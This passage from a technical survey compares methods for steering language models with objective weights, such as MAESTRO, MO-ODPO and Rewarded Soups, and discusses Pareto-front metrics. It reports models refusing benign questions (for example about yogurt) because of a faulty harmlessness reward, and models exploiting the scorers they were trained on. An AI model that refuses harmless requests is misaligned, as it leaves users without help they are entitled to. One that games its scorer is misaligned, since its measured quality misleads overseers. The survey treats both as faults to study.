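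A drawback of the term is that it pushes answers apart even when a question has the same best answer at every setting. The push is weak (β_w is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the main loss).

MI-EPO's main loss also differs from MO-ODPO's, because MO-ODPO ranks a pair once, by weighted sum, whereas MI-EPO ranks it separately on each objective and multiplies each DPO loss by that objective's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and the pair is answers A (scores 9 and 2) and B (7 and 7) from the wasp table. The weighted sums are 6.2 and 7.0, so MO-ODPO prefers B. In MI-EPO, helpfulness favours A with a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness favours B with 0.4, so the training leans towards A, although A is only slightly more helpful and much more harmful. Because the size of each score gap doesn't count in MI-EPO, the rewards don't need a common scale. The difference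 in ranking also means that the MI-EPO paper isn't quite right to describe MO-ODPO as MI-EPO without the extra term.

The tests used Alpaca-7B for safety questions and Qwen3-8B for the assistant tasks. The table gives the hypervolume and the scatter of the rewards at a fixed setting (lower scatter is better).

| Task | Hypervolume, MO-ODPO | Hypervolume, MI-EPO | Scatter, MO-ODPO | Scatter, MI-EPO |
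|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions, two objectives | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Assistant, two objectives | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Assistant, three objectives | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

On the safety questions, the scatter fell by more than half. On the assistant tasks it hardly changed, and with three objectives the merged specialists had the least scatter (0.36). Xie and colleagues attribute this to merging, which fixes the model's parameters for each mix, so the results don't depend on how well the model follows its prompt. The average weighted reward rose in all three tests, by 6% to 30%.

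### What each method needs and what the user writes

| Method | Training data | What the user writes | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable preference optimization (Guo and colleagues) | Existing answers with ratings on the objectives | A score for any of the objectives | A target reward |
| Multi-objective online DPO (Gupta and colleagues) | Questions, and a reward model per objective | A weight for every objective | A weight on the scores |
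| Multi-objective control (He and colleagues) | Questions, and a reward model per objective | A weight for every objective | A weight and a target reward |
| MI-EPO (Xie and colleagues) | Questions, and a reward model per objective | A weight for every objective | A weight on each objective's vote |

The last three prompts look almost identical, so a user couldn't tell from the prompt whether 0.2 means "count this a little" or "give me little of this". Only the method of Guo and colleagues lets the user leave an objective unspecified, in which case the model tries to do well on it. When weights must sum to one, raising one always lowers another, even if the user doesn't want to give anything up.

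It isn't clear which of the four works best. He and colleagues didn't test against MO-ODPO, Xie and colleagues didn't test against MOC, and none of the three later papers tested controllable preference optimization. All three included Rewards-in-Context and merged specialists, but these baselines can't be used to compare the methods across papers, because the papers disagree about which baseline is better. In the two-objective tests, Rewards-in-Context has the higher hypervolume in He and colleagues' results, but merged specialists do in Xie and colleagues' results.

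## Which mixes should the model see during training?

A model must train on many mixes to follow weights in the prompt, and the training program draws these mixes at random. Multi-objective online DPO, for example, draws new weights for every question. The developer decides how often each kind of mix comes up, and a poor choice can produce a model that barely responds to the weights.

### Training for an average

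Let J(w) be the average weighted reward of the model's answers when the prompt contains the mix w. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, set out the usual training goal. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, it is

maximise the average of J(w), with w drawn from Q

where Q is the distribution that the mixes come from. If the model could learn to write the best possible answers at every mix, the choice of Q would hardly matter, because that model would have the highest average under any Q. In practice one model with limited training has to compromise, and the compromise favours the mixes that come up most often.

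Lee and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose that 90% of the draws are easy mixes and 10% are hard ones, and that training could lead to either of two models:

| Model | Score on easy mixes | Score on hard mixes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Even | 7 | 4 | 6.7 |

Training produces the uneven model, although it serves users with hard mixes worse. With these gains and losses, the even model has the higher average only if more than half of the draws are hard mixes. A developer could draw hard mixes more often, but would first need to know which ones they are.

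### The Dirichlet distribution

Most teams draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one setting per objective, the concentration. If all the concentrations are 1, every mix is equally likely. Below 1, the draws move towards the extremes, where one objective has nearly all the weight, and above 1 they gather around equal weights. For two objectives with the same concentration, the draws fall like this:

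| Concentration | One objective has more than 90% of the weight | Both have between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% of draws | 13% of draws |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

A model trained at a concentration of 5 therefore almost never sees a prompt like "95% helpful, 5% harmless".

The concentrations can also differ between rewards. With 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the average mix is two thirds helpfulness and one third harmlessness. Raising both numbers in proportion keeps that average and brings the draws closer to it.

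### How the front collapses

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data at each of the three settings in the table. A concentration of 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the answers got nearly the same average scores whatever the weights in the prompt. With a concentration of 0.5, the scores varied with the weights again.

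Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with multi-objective online DPO sometimes collapsed when the concentration was too low or too high. On the helpful-and-harmless data, a low concentration produced a model that could write helpful answers or harmless answers but nothing in between. On Reddit summaries, a high concentration produced a model whose answers all clustered around one point on the front. They chose 1.0 for the helpful-and-harmless data and 0.7 for the summaries.

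Wang, Kidambi and colleagues also worked on summaries, with one reward for factual consistency and another for quality. Their main method changes the model's parameters to suit the weights, but they included a model that reads the weights from the prompt, and its fronts had largely collapsed. Size made a difference. A model with 60 million parameters collapsed to a point, while one with 770 million had a much better spread. With a policy of 3 billion parameters, the team compared concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that lower values made the models respond more to the weights, sometimes with slightly worse trade-offs. (The paper describes the 0.3 distribution as "more narrow", which is confusing, since it pushes the draws out to the extremes.)

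Summaries do better with mixes drawn near the extremes, as does the pairing of humour with helpfulness, while the pairing of harmlessness with helpfulness does better with mixes drawn near the centre. A measurement by Lee and colleagues may explain the difference. They took answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. Unrelated rewards would agree half the time.

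| Objectives | Data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Helpful-and-harmless | 26.0% |
| Humour and helpfulness | Helpful-and-harmless | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit summaries | 43.6% |

When two objectives conflict strongly, a model easily learns that the extremes require different answers, but it needs more training on the mixes in between. When they conflict weakly, a 60/40 mix and a 40/60 mix have almost the same best answer, so only the extreme mixes teach the model to change its answer. This is a guess, but it fits the results of all three teams.

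Without a reliable rule for choosing the concentration, developers have to do a training run for each value they try. Three nine-hour runs take as much time as a 27-hour method that needs no tuning. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues listed automatic tuning of the sampling distribution as future work.

### Moving the draws towards badly served mixes

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the concentrations while the model trains. The prompt opens with the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A system message then tells the model to prioritize objectives with higher weights and describes each objective in one line. For example, it describes harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content".

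The training goal becomes a contest:

maximise over the model, minimise over the concentrations α: the average of J(w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

The minimising side, called the adversary, is a small program that controls one number per objective, the concentration. It adjusts the concentrations to favour mixes where the model's answers score badly, and the model trains on mixes from the resulting distribution.

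The adversary chooses a Dirichlet distribution, which covers a neighbourhood of mixes. If it picked the single worst mix each time, only improvements at that mix would count, and training would jump whenever a different mix became the worst. Lee and colleagues keep each concentration parameter between 0.001 and 100, so the draws always have some spread.

Both concentrations start at 1, and each iteration has two parts. In the adversary's part:

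1. The program takes eight questions and draws a mix for each from the current distribution.
2. The model answers them, and the reward models score the answers.
3. The program converts the scores into payoffs and updates the concentrations.

Then the program draws 64 questions with mixes from the updated distribution, and PPO trains the model on the weighted sum of the rewards. The adversary adds only eight answers for every 64 questions and has no neural network to train.

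### One update by hand

The payoff has to be comparable across objectives. If helpfulness scores varied by ten points and harmlessness scores by one, the adversary would react almost only to helpfulness. The program therefore compares each answer with the other seven, one objective at a time:

relative score = average of σ( this answer's score − another answer's score )

An answer that ties with another gets 0.5 from that comparison, an answer one point ahead gets 0.73, and an answer three points ahead gets 0.95. The relative scores lie between 0 and 1 on every objective, and their weighted sum is the payoff. The adversary then multiplies each concentration by a factor:

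new α = α × exp(−η × g)

g = average of (payoff − mean payoff) × (log w − ψ(α) + ψ(sum of all α))

Here w is the objective's weight in the mix, and η is the step size, which is 0.1 for two objectives. ψ is the digamma function, which makes the last bracket average zero over many draws. With two concentrations, both equal to 1, the bracket is log w + 1.

This example uses four answers instead of eight and assumes that the model does well at the extremes and badly in the middle. The table shows the calculation of g for harmlessness.

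| Harmless / helpful | Payoff | Payoff − mean | log w + 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.134 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.49 | −0.073 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.013 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −1.30 | −0.195 |

The products average −0.037, so the harmlessness concentration rises from 1 to exp(0.1 × 0.037), or about 1.004. The example is symmetric, so the helpfulness concentration rises by the same amount. With both above 1, the next mixes will fall slightly more often near the centre, where the model did badly. If the payoffs had been reversed, both concentrations would have dropped to 0.996 and the draws would have moved away from the centre. A single step changes very little, but one pass through the training data contains several hundred steps.

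Lee and colleagues call this update a heuristic. An exact gradient would also account for how the concentrations affect the other answers in the batch, which set the relative scores. The relative scores don't seem to be essential, since the fronts barely changed when the team instead rescaled each reward by its known minimum and maximum. The main benefit of relative scores is that nobody has to know the reward ranges in advance.

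### A low score can mean a hard trade-off

The adversary picks the mixes where the model scores lowest, but some low scores can't be raised by training. In the wasp example, the best available answer has a weighted sum of 7.0 at equal weights, but above 8 when either objective dominates. A model that always chose the best answer would still score lowest at equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing that mix even though the model couldn't improve on it. Relative scores don't remove the problem, because a compromise answer usually ranks in the middle on both objectives.

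The same pattern appears in the real tests. Lee and colleagues report that the weighted reward is far higher at the two extremes than near the centre, and they take this as a sign that the adversary concentrates on mixes where the rewards conflict. It may well do that, but a mix where the rewards conflict is not necessarily one where the model is poorly trained. Telling the two apart would require the best score the model could reach at each mix, which would take one training run per mix.

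This makes the result for humour and helpfulness a little surprising, because a fixed concentration of 5 collapsed the front there, while MAESTRO did well. Perhaps the even start helps because the model learns to respond at the extremes before the draws move inwards. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses a fixed schedule that moves the opposite way, from equal weights out towards the extremes.

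### Tests on Llama-2 7B

The main tests used BeaverTails, a dataset of about 30,000 training questions, many of them harmful. Lee and colleagues trained a model for harmlessness and helpfulness and another for humour and helpfulness, and tested each at eleven mixes. The baselines were:

- one RLHF run per mix;
- merged specialists;
- Bone Soups, which merges specialists trained on lopsided mixes instead of single objectives;
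- Rewards-in-Context;
- Panacea, a single model that takes the weights through its parameters.

In the table, "worst mix" is the method's lowest average weighted reward on any of the eleven mixes. Scores are means over five repetitions, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst mix, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst mix, humour–helpful |
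|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Merged specialists | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| One run per mix | 101.94 | – | – | – | – |

MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume on both pairs, and its lead is larger at the worst mix, which the adversarial training is meant to improve. It uses less compute than merged specialists mainly because they need two training runs, each about as long as MAESTRO's single run. The adversary has little to do with this difference.

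Lee and colleagues compare MAESTRO's front with that of eleven separate models, each trained on one mix, and find that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it. This is surprising because a model trained on only one mix should do at least as well on that mix. The separate runs may have stopped short of their best, or training on one mix may help the MAESTRO model with similar mixes.

On Reddit summaries, the results were much weaker. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48, about the same as Bone Soups' 1.47. Its worst mix scored −0.28, behind Bone Soups (−0.18), Rewards-in-Context (−0.24) and merged specialists (−0.27). Only Panacea did worse on this measure, which is the one MAESTRO targets. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the weak conflict between the two rewards, which leaves the adversary little to find. When they used a different summary-quality reward model, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, and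 even separate runs for each mix spread out only slightly.

The best evidence that the adversary helps is the comparison with the three fixed concentrations, where everything else stayed the same. The baselines differ from MAESTRO in many ways. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered as wide a range as the best fixed setting, with a somewhat better trade-off across it. For humour and helpfulness, the gain was substantial, and none of the fixed settings covered the hard mixes. Only three fixed settings were tested, though, and all of them treat the two objectives alike. A concentration of 2, or an unequal pair of concentrations, might have come closer to MAESTRO.

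Without the system message that describes the objectives, the model covered less of the range at the extremes. MAESTRO outperformed Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the learning rate.

### Other scorers

Every method trained with the reward models that later scored it. To see how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues rescored the answers the models had already written for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that no method had used. MAESTRO still had the outermost front, but the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

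Lee and colleagues' explanation is that Rewards-in-Context learns to imitate particular scorers because its training labels are their scores. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards whatever its scorers overrate, so it isn't obvious why Rewards-in-Context should suffer more. Rewards-in-Context also already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on this pair under the original scorers.

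The new scorers also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model for the helpful-and-harmless data. At high harmlessness weights, the trained models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals high, while the new one scored them low. As a result, half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. The refusal of the hunting question looks like the same fault on a smaller scale, although Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because refusing is usually correct on that dataset.

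### Other objectives

Because the prompt names the objectives in words, a user can name one that the model hasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues tested a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness with prompts about humour and helpfulness, and a model trained on humour and helpfulness with prompts about harmlessness and helpfulness. They changed only the text at the start of the prompt. On both datasets, the transferred model traced most of a Pareto front, while the supervised model that training started from covered only a fraction of that range.

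Lee and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to read a stated preference and act on it, whatever the objectives. The test supports a weaker claim, because helpfulness was in both the training and test pairs, and only the other objective was new. The system message also explains the new objective, and for humour the explanation includes the instruction to "keep it brief and casual". A model that had learned to be less thorough as the helpfulness weight fell would already follow part of that instruction. A pair in which both objectives were new would be a harder test.

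### How far the results carry

Lee and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, on the same base model and mostly with shared settings. They left out the step of Bone Soups that tunes merging, because the released code runs it on data that overlaps with the training set. They also reimplemented multi-objective online DPO, the method closest to MAESTRO, and tried several concentrations, learning rates and penalty strengths. The online DPO front stayed collapsed even after four passes through the data, so they left the method out of the main comparison.

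They offer a reason that applies to any method that learns from pairs of the model's own answers. If one answer beats the other on both objectives, it wins at every mix, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The method therefore needs a starting model that already writes some helpful answers and some harmless ones to the same question. Gupta and colleagues got a well-spread front with larger models, longer training and updates to all the parameters. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own set-up.

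A newer model than Llama-2 7B might follow the weights more easily and leave less for the adversary to correct, but prompt conditioning can have a weak effect on a recent model too. Karouzos and Aletras trained a prompt-conditioned baseline on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and measured its span, the gap between the highest and lowest average score as the weights change. The span was 0.300 for helpfulness and 0.379 for harmlessness, compared with 1.931 and 1.982 for their own method, which puts the weights into the model's parameters.

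## How is the Pareto front of one conditioned model measured?

Researchers measure the trade-offs of a preference-conditioned model by running it at many weights and scoring the answers. With two objectives, most teams follow the same steps:

1. Set the weight on the first objective to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and give the rest to the second objective. This makes eleven settings.
2. At each setting, generate an answer to every prompt in a test set that the model didn't train on.
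3. Score the answers with one reward model per objective, and average each score over the prompts.
4. Plot the eleven pairs of averages.
5. Discard the dominated points. A point is dominated if another point beats it on one objective and at least matches it on the other.

The remaining points are the model's measured Pareto front. They are the best trade-offs this model reached, and a better model could have a front further out.

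Karouzos and Aletras used 1,354 test prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, which required 14,894 answers per model across all preference settings. The number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) needed 21 settings for three objectives and 126 for five, in steps of 0.2. For ten objectives, they needed 715 even with wider steps of 0.25.

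Some fronts are measured without generating any answers. When Zhong and colleagues trained their model with DPO, they plotted how often it ranked pairs of test answers in the same order as the dataset's labels. For their tests with up to ten chat styles, they plotted the prediction loss on example answers. Those fronts therefore don't measure the answers a user would read.

### Hypervolume

Suppose a sweep with only three settings gives these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

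| Weights (helpful / harmless) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The most common summary is the hypervolume, which with two objectives is an area. It covers everything between a reference point, here (0, 0), and the front. We can cut it into vertical strips:

- From helpfulness 0 to 0.2, the front is 0.9 high, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
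- From 0.2 to 0.6, it is 0.7 high, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
- From 0.6 to 0.9, it is 0.2 high, which gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The total is 0.52. It grows when a point on the front moves outwards or a new point fills a gap, and dominated points do not change it.

The hypervolume calculation doesn't use the weights, though. A model that reversed the weights would give the (0.2, 0.9) answers to a user who asks only for helpfulness and the (0.9, 0.2) answers to a user who asks only for harmlessness. It would have the same three points, so its hypervolume would also be 0.52.

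### Metrics that use the weights

The inner product distinguishes the backwards model from the correct one. At each setting, we multiply each average score by its weight in the prompt and add the products, then average these sums over all the settings. The correct model gets 0.9, 0.65 and 0.9, which average about 0.82, while the backwards model gets 0.2, 0.65 and 0.2, which average 0.35.

Lee and colleagues report two more numbers based on these weighted rewards. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest of them, which is the "worst mix" in the MAESTRO results. The preference gap is the highest minus the lowest. Karouzos and Aletras add the span (the range of an objective's average score over the sweep) and two other measures of control:

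- The non-dominated count is the number of different points left after discarding the dominated ones.
- A reversal is a step where an objective's weight goes up and its average score goes down.

The table compares the correct model and the backwards one with a third model that ignores the weights and always averages 0.75 on both objectives.

| Metric | Correct | Backwards | Ignores the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
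| Hypervolume | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.56** |
| Inner product | **0.82** | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 0.65 | 0.20 | **0.75** |
| Preference gap (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0** |
| Span, each objective | **0.7** | **0.7** | 0 |
| Non-dominated points | **3** | **3** | 1 |
| Reversals, both objectives (lower is better) | **0** | 4 | **0** |

The model that ignores the weights wins on three metrics and ties on a fourth. This is partly fair, since a user who wants equal weights is better off with it (0.75 against 0.65), but nobody can steer it. Lee and colleagues warn that the preference gap can be small because a model ignores the weights, and a model can have zero reversals for the same reason. The span shows that the scores moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction. The inner product is the best single metric in this example, but a fixed model that averaged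 0.85 on both objectives would beat the correct model on that too.

### Where the metrics disagree

These problems also appear in real results. Karouzos and Aletras tested task arithmetic, which adds the parameter changes of two specialist models, at 25 combinations on Qwen3-4B. It had a higher hypervolume than a prompt-conditioned model (0.7645 versus 0.7466). But only one of its 25 points was non-dominated, while the prompt-conditioned model had four non-dominated points, so a user of task arithmetic would have only one sensible choice.

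A high non-dominated count can be just as misleading, because the points can differ from each other without together improving on the base model. On Qwen3.5-9B, a merging method confusingly named Preference Vector had seven non-dominated points out of eleven. Its hypervolume was 0.6839, slightly below the 0.6850 of the untrained base model, which has only one point.

A wide span may come from settings that perform badly. On maths problems with formatting instructions, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy varied by 0.767 under a method that routes between specialists' parameters and by 0.483 under LambdaMix, the method Karouzos and Aletras propose. LambdaMix still had the higher hypervolume (0.8895 against 0.8233) because the other method's extra range was at low accuracy.

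Counting reversals doesn't account for their size, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 1. The count also needs to be compared with chance. If the preference weights had no effect and the scores varied at random, about half of the ten steps would go down. The prompt-conditioned model on Olmo 3 7B had five reversals on each objective, as expected if the weights had no effect. In a test on rewriting comments, one baseline had no reversals on its second objective because its score was identical at all eleven settings.

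In Lee and colleagues' comparison of five methods on Reddit summaries, Panacea had the best inner product (0.670) and the worst hypervolume (0.790). Its weighted reward ranged from −0.62 to about 2.5 across settings, so a few very good settings offset the bad ones in the inner product. Zhong and colleagues also report sparsity and spacing, which measure the gaps between points on the front. In one of their comparisons, merged specialists did much better than Panacea on both, although Panacea had the higher hypervolume (840 against 519). Both measures can favour a short front because its points are close together.

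### The reference point and the scale

Hypervolume also depends on where the area starts. If we move the reference point from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the ranking of two of the invented models flips:

| Reference point | Correct model | Model that ignores the weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.52 | **0.56** |
| (−1, −1) | **3.32** | 3.06 |

Moving the reference point further away lengthens the strip of hypervolume beneath the best score on each axis, so the ranking depends more on the highest score a model gets on each objective separately. The correct model's highest score is 0.9 on both objectives, and the other model's is 0.75.

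Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any compared method got on each objective, so including one very bad method moves the point and can change the ranking of the others. Karouzos and Aletras avoid this by fixing theirs in advance at −9 on both the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, but that is far below their results. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.501 and 8.622 at one setting. After rescaling, this single point has a hypervolume of 0.789, about 90% of the whole front's 0.8735. Percentage differences between methods therefore look small even when the methods cover very different ranges.

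Rescaling a reward can change which model has the higher average inner product, but not which has the larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. Suppose models P and Q ignore the weights, and their average scores are always (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), with harmlessness second. Over evenly spread weights, their inner products average 0.60 and 0.55, so P leads. If we multiply every harmlessness score by three, the averages become 0.90 and 1.15, and Q leads, although no answer has changed. The hypervolumes go from 0.27 and 0.30 to 0.81 and 0.90, so Q leads both times. Rescaling also doesn't affect which points are non-dominated or which reversals occur.

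Hypervolumes therefore can't be compared between papers, and often can't be compared within one paper either. In Zhong and colleagues' main results, they range from 0.01 to 17,097 because the scores and the number of objectives differ between tests.

### Which trade-offs weighted sums can reach

Most of these models train on weighted sums, and no weights select answer C in the wasp example. This is less of a problem for average scores, because a model can reach the trade-offs in between by mixing answers, as with the heat pump. A model that gives answer B (7 and 7) half the time and the refusal (1 and 10) the other half averages 4 and 8.5, which is better than C's 4 and 8.

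Zhong and colleagues prove the general version:

1. Take any two policies, meaning two ways of answering prompts. A third policy can follow the first with probability p and the second otherwise.
2. Its average rewards lie on the straight line between the averages of the other two. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, which means that it has no dents.
3. At any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. On the Pareto front, the slope of this line corresponds to a pair of non-negative weights.
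4. With those weights, no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the point on the front.

The penalty on a mixture for drifting from the original model is at most the average of the two separate penalties. The proof treats this penalty as if it also averaged exactly, so mixing does at least as well as the proof requires and the conclusion holds for RLHF.

This answers half of a classic objection to weighted sums, which Das and Dennis published in 1997 and engineers still cite. They pointed out that weights can't reach a front point where no such touching line exists, as *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) recounts. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums find only the two end points of a front that bends inwards all the way. If a model can produce any mixture of answers, its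 front for average rewards has no inward bends, so this objection doesn't apply.

Evenly spread weights don't give evenly spread points on the Pareto front, and flat stretches of the front are the worst case. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) analyses a problem whose front is a straight line with many points on it. If each choice of weights returns one solution, any set of weights reaches at most three of those points.

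The coin toss shows why. Answer B scores higher than the refusal at every helpfulness weight above 1/3 and lower at every weight below it. At 1/3, all mixtures of the two tie. The half-and-half mixture is therefore optimal for some weight, as proved, but a sweep in steps of 0.1 misses it because it never tests 1/3.

The drift penalty makes this jump more gradual. Suppose the original model writes only B or the refusal, each half the time. With a penalty strength β of 1, the optimal model under RLHF writes B with probability 43% at a helpfulness weight of 0.3 and 65% at 0.4. With β at 0.1, the probabilities are 5% and 99.8%, so the change is nearly a jump again. A model strongly optimized for its rewards therefore tends to have a front with large gaps in the flat parts.

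*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of weight-saving structural designs, explains that weights pick out points by the slope of the Pareto front. The slope changes quickly at a sharp bend, so many evenly spaced weights land there. A sweep can therefore leave a gap elsewhere on the front where good trade-offs exist, and checking for them by adding weights in that region takes little compute.

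The proof also assumes a model that can produce any distribution of answers at any preference weights. Lee and colleagues call this an idealisation for a single set of parameters. One network uses the same parameters for all preference weights, so improving its answers at one setting can worsen them at another, and its real front may still bend inwards.

Dominated points are a sign of this kind of failure. If a model maximised the weighted sum at every setting, no setting could dominate another, because the dominated one would have a lower sum at its own weights. (This ignores the drift penalty and settings with a weight of zero.) On Qwen3.5-9B, only five of the eleven points from Karouzos and Aletras's prompt-conditioned model were non-dominated, so the model fell short at several settings, unless noise in the scores moved the points.

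The true front isn't known, so researchers usually approximate it by training a separate model for each mix of rewards. Zhong and colleagues trained eleven of these, and Panacea's front was better than the front those models formed. MAESTRO's front also matched or exceeded that of its separate runs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the model learns for one objective helps with the other. That may be right, but either way, separate runs, as people actually train them, aren't a reliable upper limit.

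### Can we trust the scores?

All of these metrics rely on the reward scores being accurate, and most tests use the same reward models that trained the model. For the rewriting task, Karouzos and Aletras use the same measure of wording overlap and the same Qwen3-8B evaluator in training and testing. When training and testing share a scorer, a model can improve its measured front by giving answers that the scorer overrates. This may be one reason Rewards-in-Context did badly under reward models it wasn't trained with.

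Maths problems are safer because a program can check the answer against a known solution. Automatic checks still have loopholes, though. For example, one formatting instruction in Karouzos and Aletras' test asks for the whole response as a single valid JSON object (a structured data format), but the check accepts any valid JSON value, including a bare number.

The names of the objectives can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues score humour with a classifier that separates humorous text from other text, and they say it rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations. Their models also generated at most 128 tokens per answer, or roughly a hundred words. Their "humour against helpfulness" front is therefore partly a trade-off between short and longer replies, and it doesn't cover answers of several paragraphs.

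Some pairs of rewards, such as the two for Lee and colleagues' summaries, hardly conflict. For such pairs, a short front is little evidence about the model, and the differences between methods are smaller. On those summaries, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume was 0.008, but its standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds was 0.111, so the comparison is a tie.

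Many papers report fewer than five runs. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated runs, and they generate one answer per prompt. Their rewriting test has 111 comments, so one comment changes the average rejection score (how often the evaluator finds no sign of a personal attribute) by 0.009. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt-conditioned model's score on this objective varies by only that much across all settings. The best version of LambdaMix beat the strongest baseline by 0.0085 in hypervolume, about as much as it would gain if one more comment passed the check at every setting. The differences on their other two tasks are mostly much larger.

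The average score for a reward can also rise with its weight while the scores of individual answers fall. Over the 1,354 test prompts, LambdaMix's average harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B never fell when the weight on harmlessness rose. But for a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, the answer scored 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with half the weight and 10.6 with all of it, so a user who moved from none to half would have got a more harmful answer by the scorer's measure. Reporting the share of prompts whose scores move in the right direction would reveal this, unlike the metrics above.

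Outside judges have tested a few of these methods. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo rated directional preference alignment less favourably than the method's own reward model did. Gemini compared MO-ODPO with its baselines, which is a good test of quality but not of how well the weights control the output, because the rule for winning a prompt doesn't use them.

These judges are also models and may share biases with the reward models, such as a preference for longer answers. A direct test of control would show people two answers from the same model, written with preference weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, and ask which was meant for the user who wanted more helpfulness. They would pick correctly about half the time if the weights had no effect on the answers, and almost never if the weights had the opposite of their intended effect.

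## Do the numbers work better in the prompt or in the model's parameters?

Most of the methods so far put the user's numbers in the prompt. Parameter conditioning instead uses them to change the model's parameters before it writes an answer. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about which works better. Karouzos and Aletras found that the scores of a model whose parameters vary with the preference weights usually moved much further than those of a model that read the weights from its prompt. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO, which reads the weights from its prompt, did better than Panacea, which builds them into its parameters.

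### Low-rank adapters

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Storing a full set of matrices for every mix of objectives would take far too much memory, so most parameter methods leave the original matrices alone and train small additions called low-rank adapters (LoRA). For each matrix W0, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + B·A

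If W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

Zhong and colleagues point out that a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model still has nearly 20 million parameters, which is too many to generate from scratch for each preference vector. The methods below train a few parts once and use the preference numbers to combine them.

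### Averaging specialists

Rewarded Soups is the method behind the "merged specialists" in earlier comparisons. Its specialists all start from the same model, and its formula for the merged parameters is

θ(w) = w1·θ1 + w2·θ2 + … + wk·θk

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and training raises it to 0.70 in the helpfulness specialist and lowers it to 0.40 in the harmlessness specialist. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the merged model uses 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

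It is surprising that interpolating between the parameters of fine-tuned models works. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues attribute it to linear mode connectivity, which means that the straight line between models fine-tuned from the same start often contains other good models. But Rewarded Soups never trains the models along that line.

An idealised case shows when mixing specialists should succeed. Suppose we average the logarithms of the specialists' probabilities instead of their parameters, which amounts to the same thing if the specialists differ only in their last layer. An ideal specialist for objective i, trained with a drift penalty of strength β, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r_i/β). Averaging the logarithms with weights w1 and w2 gives

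π_ref × exp( (w1·r1 + w2·r2) / β )

up to a constant, and this is exactly the best model for that mix.

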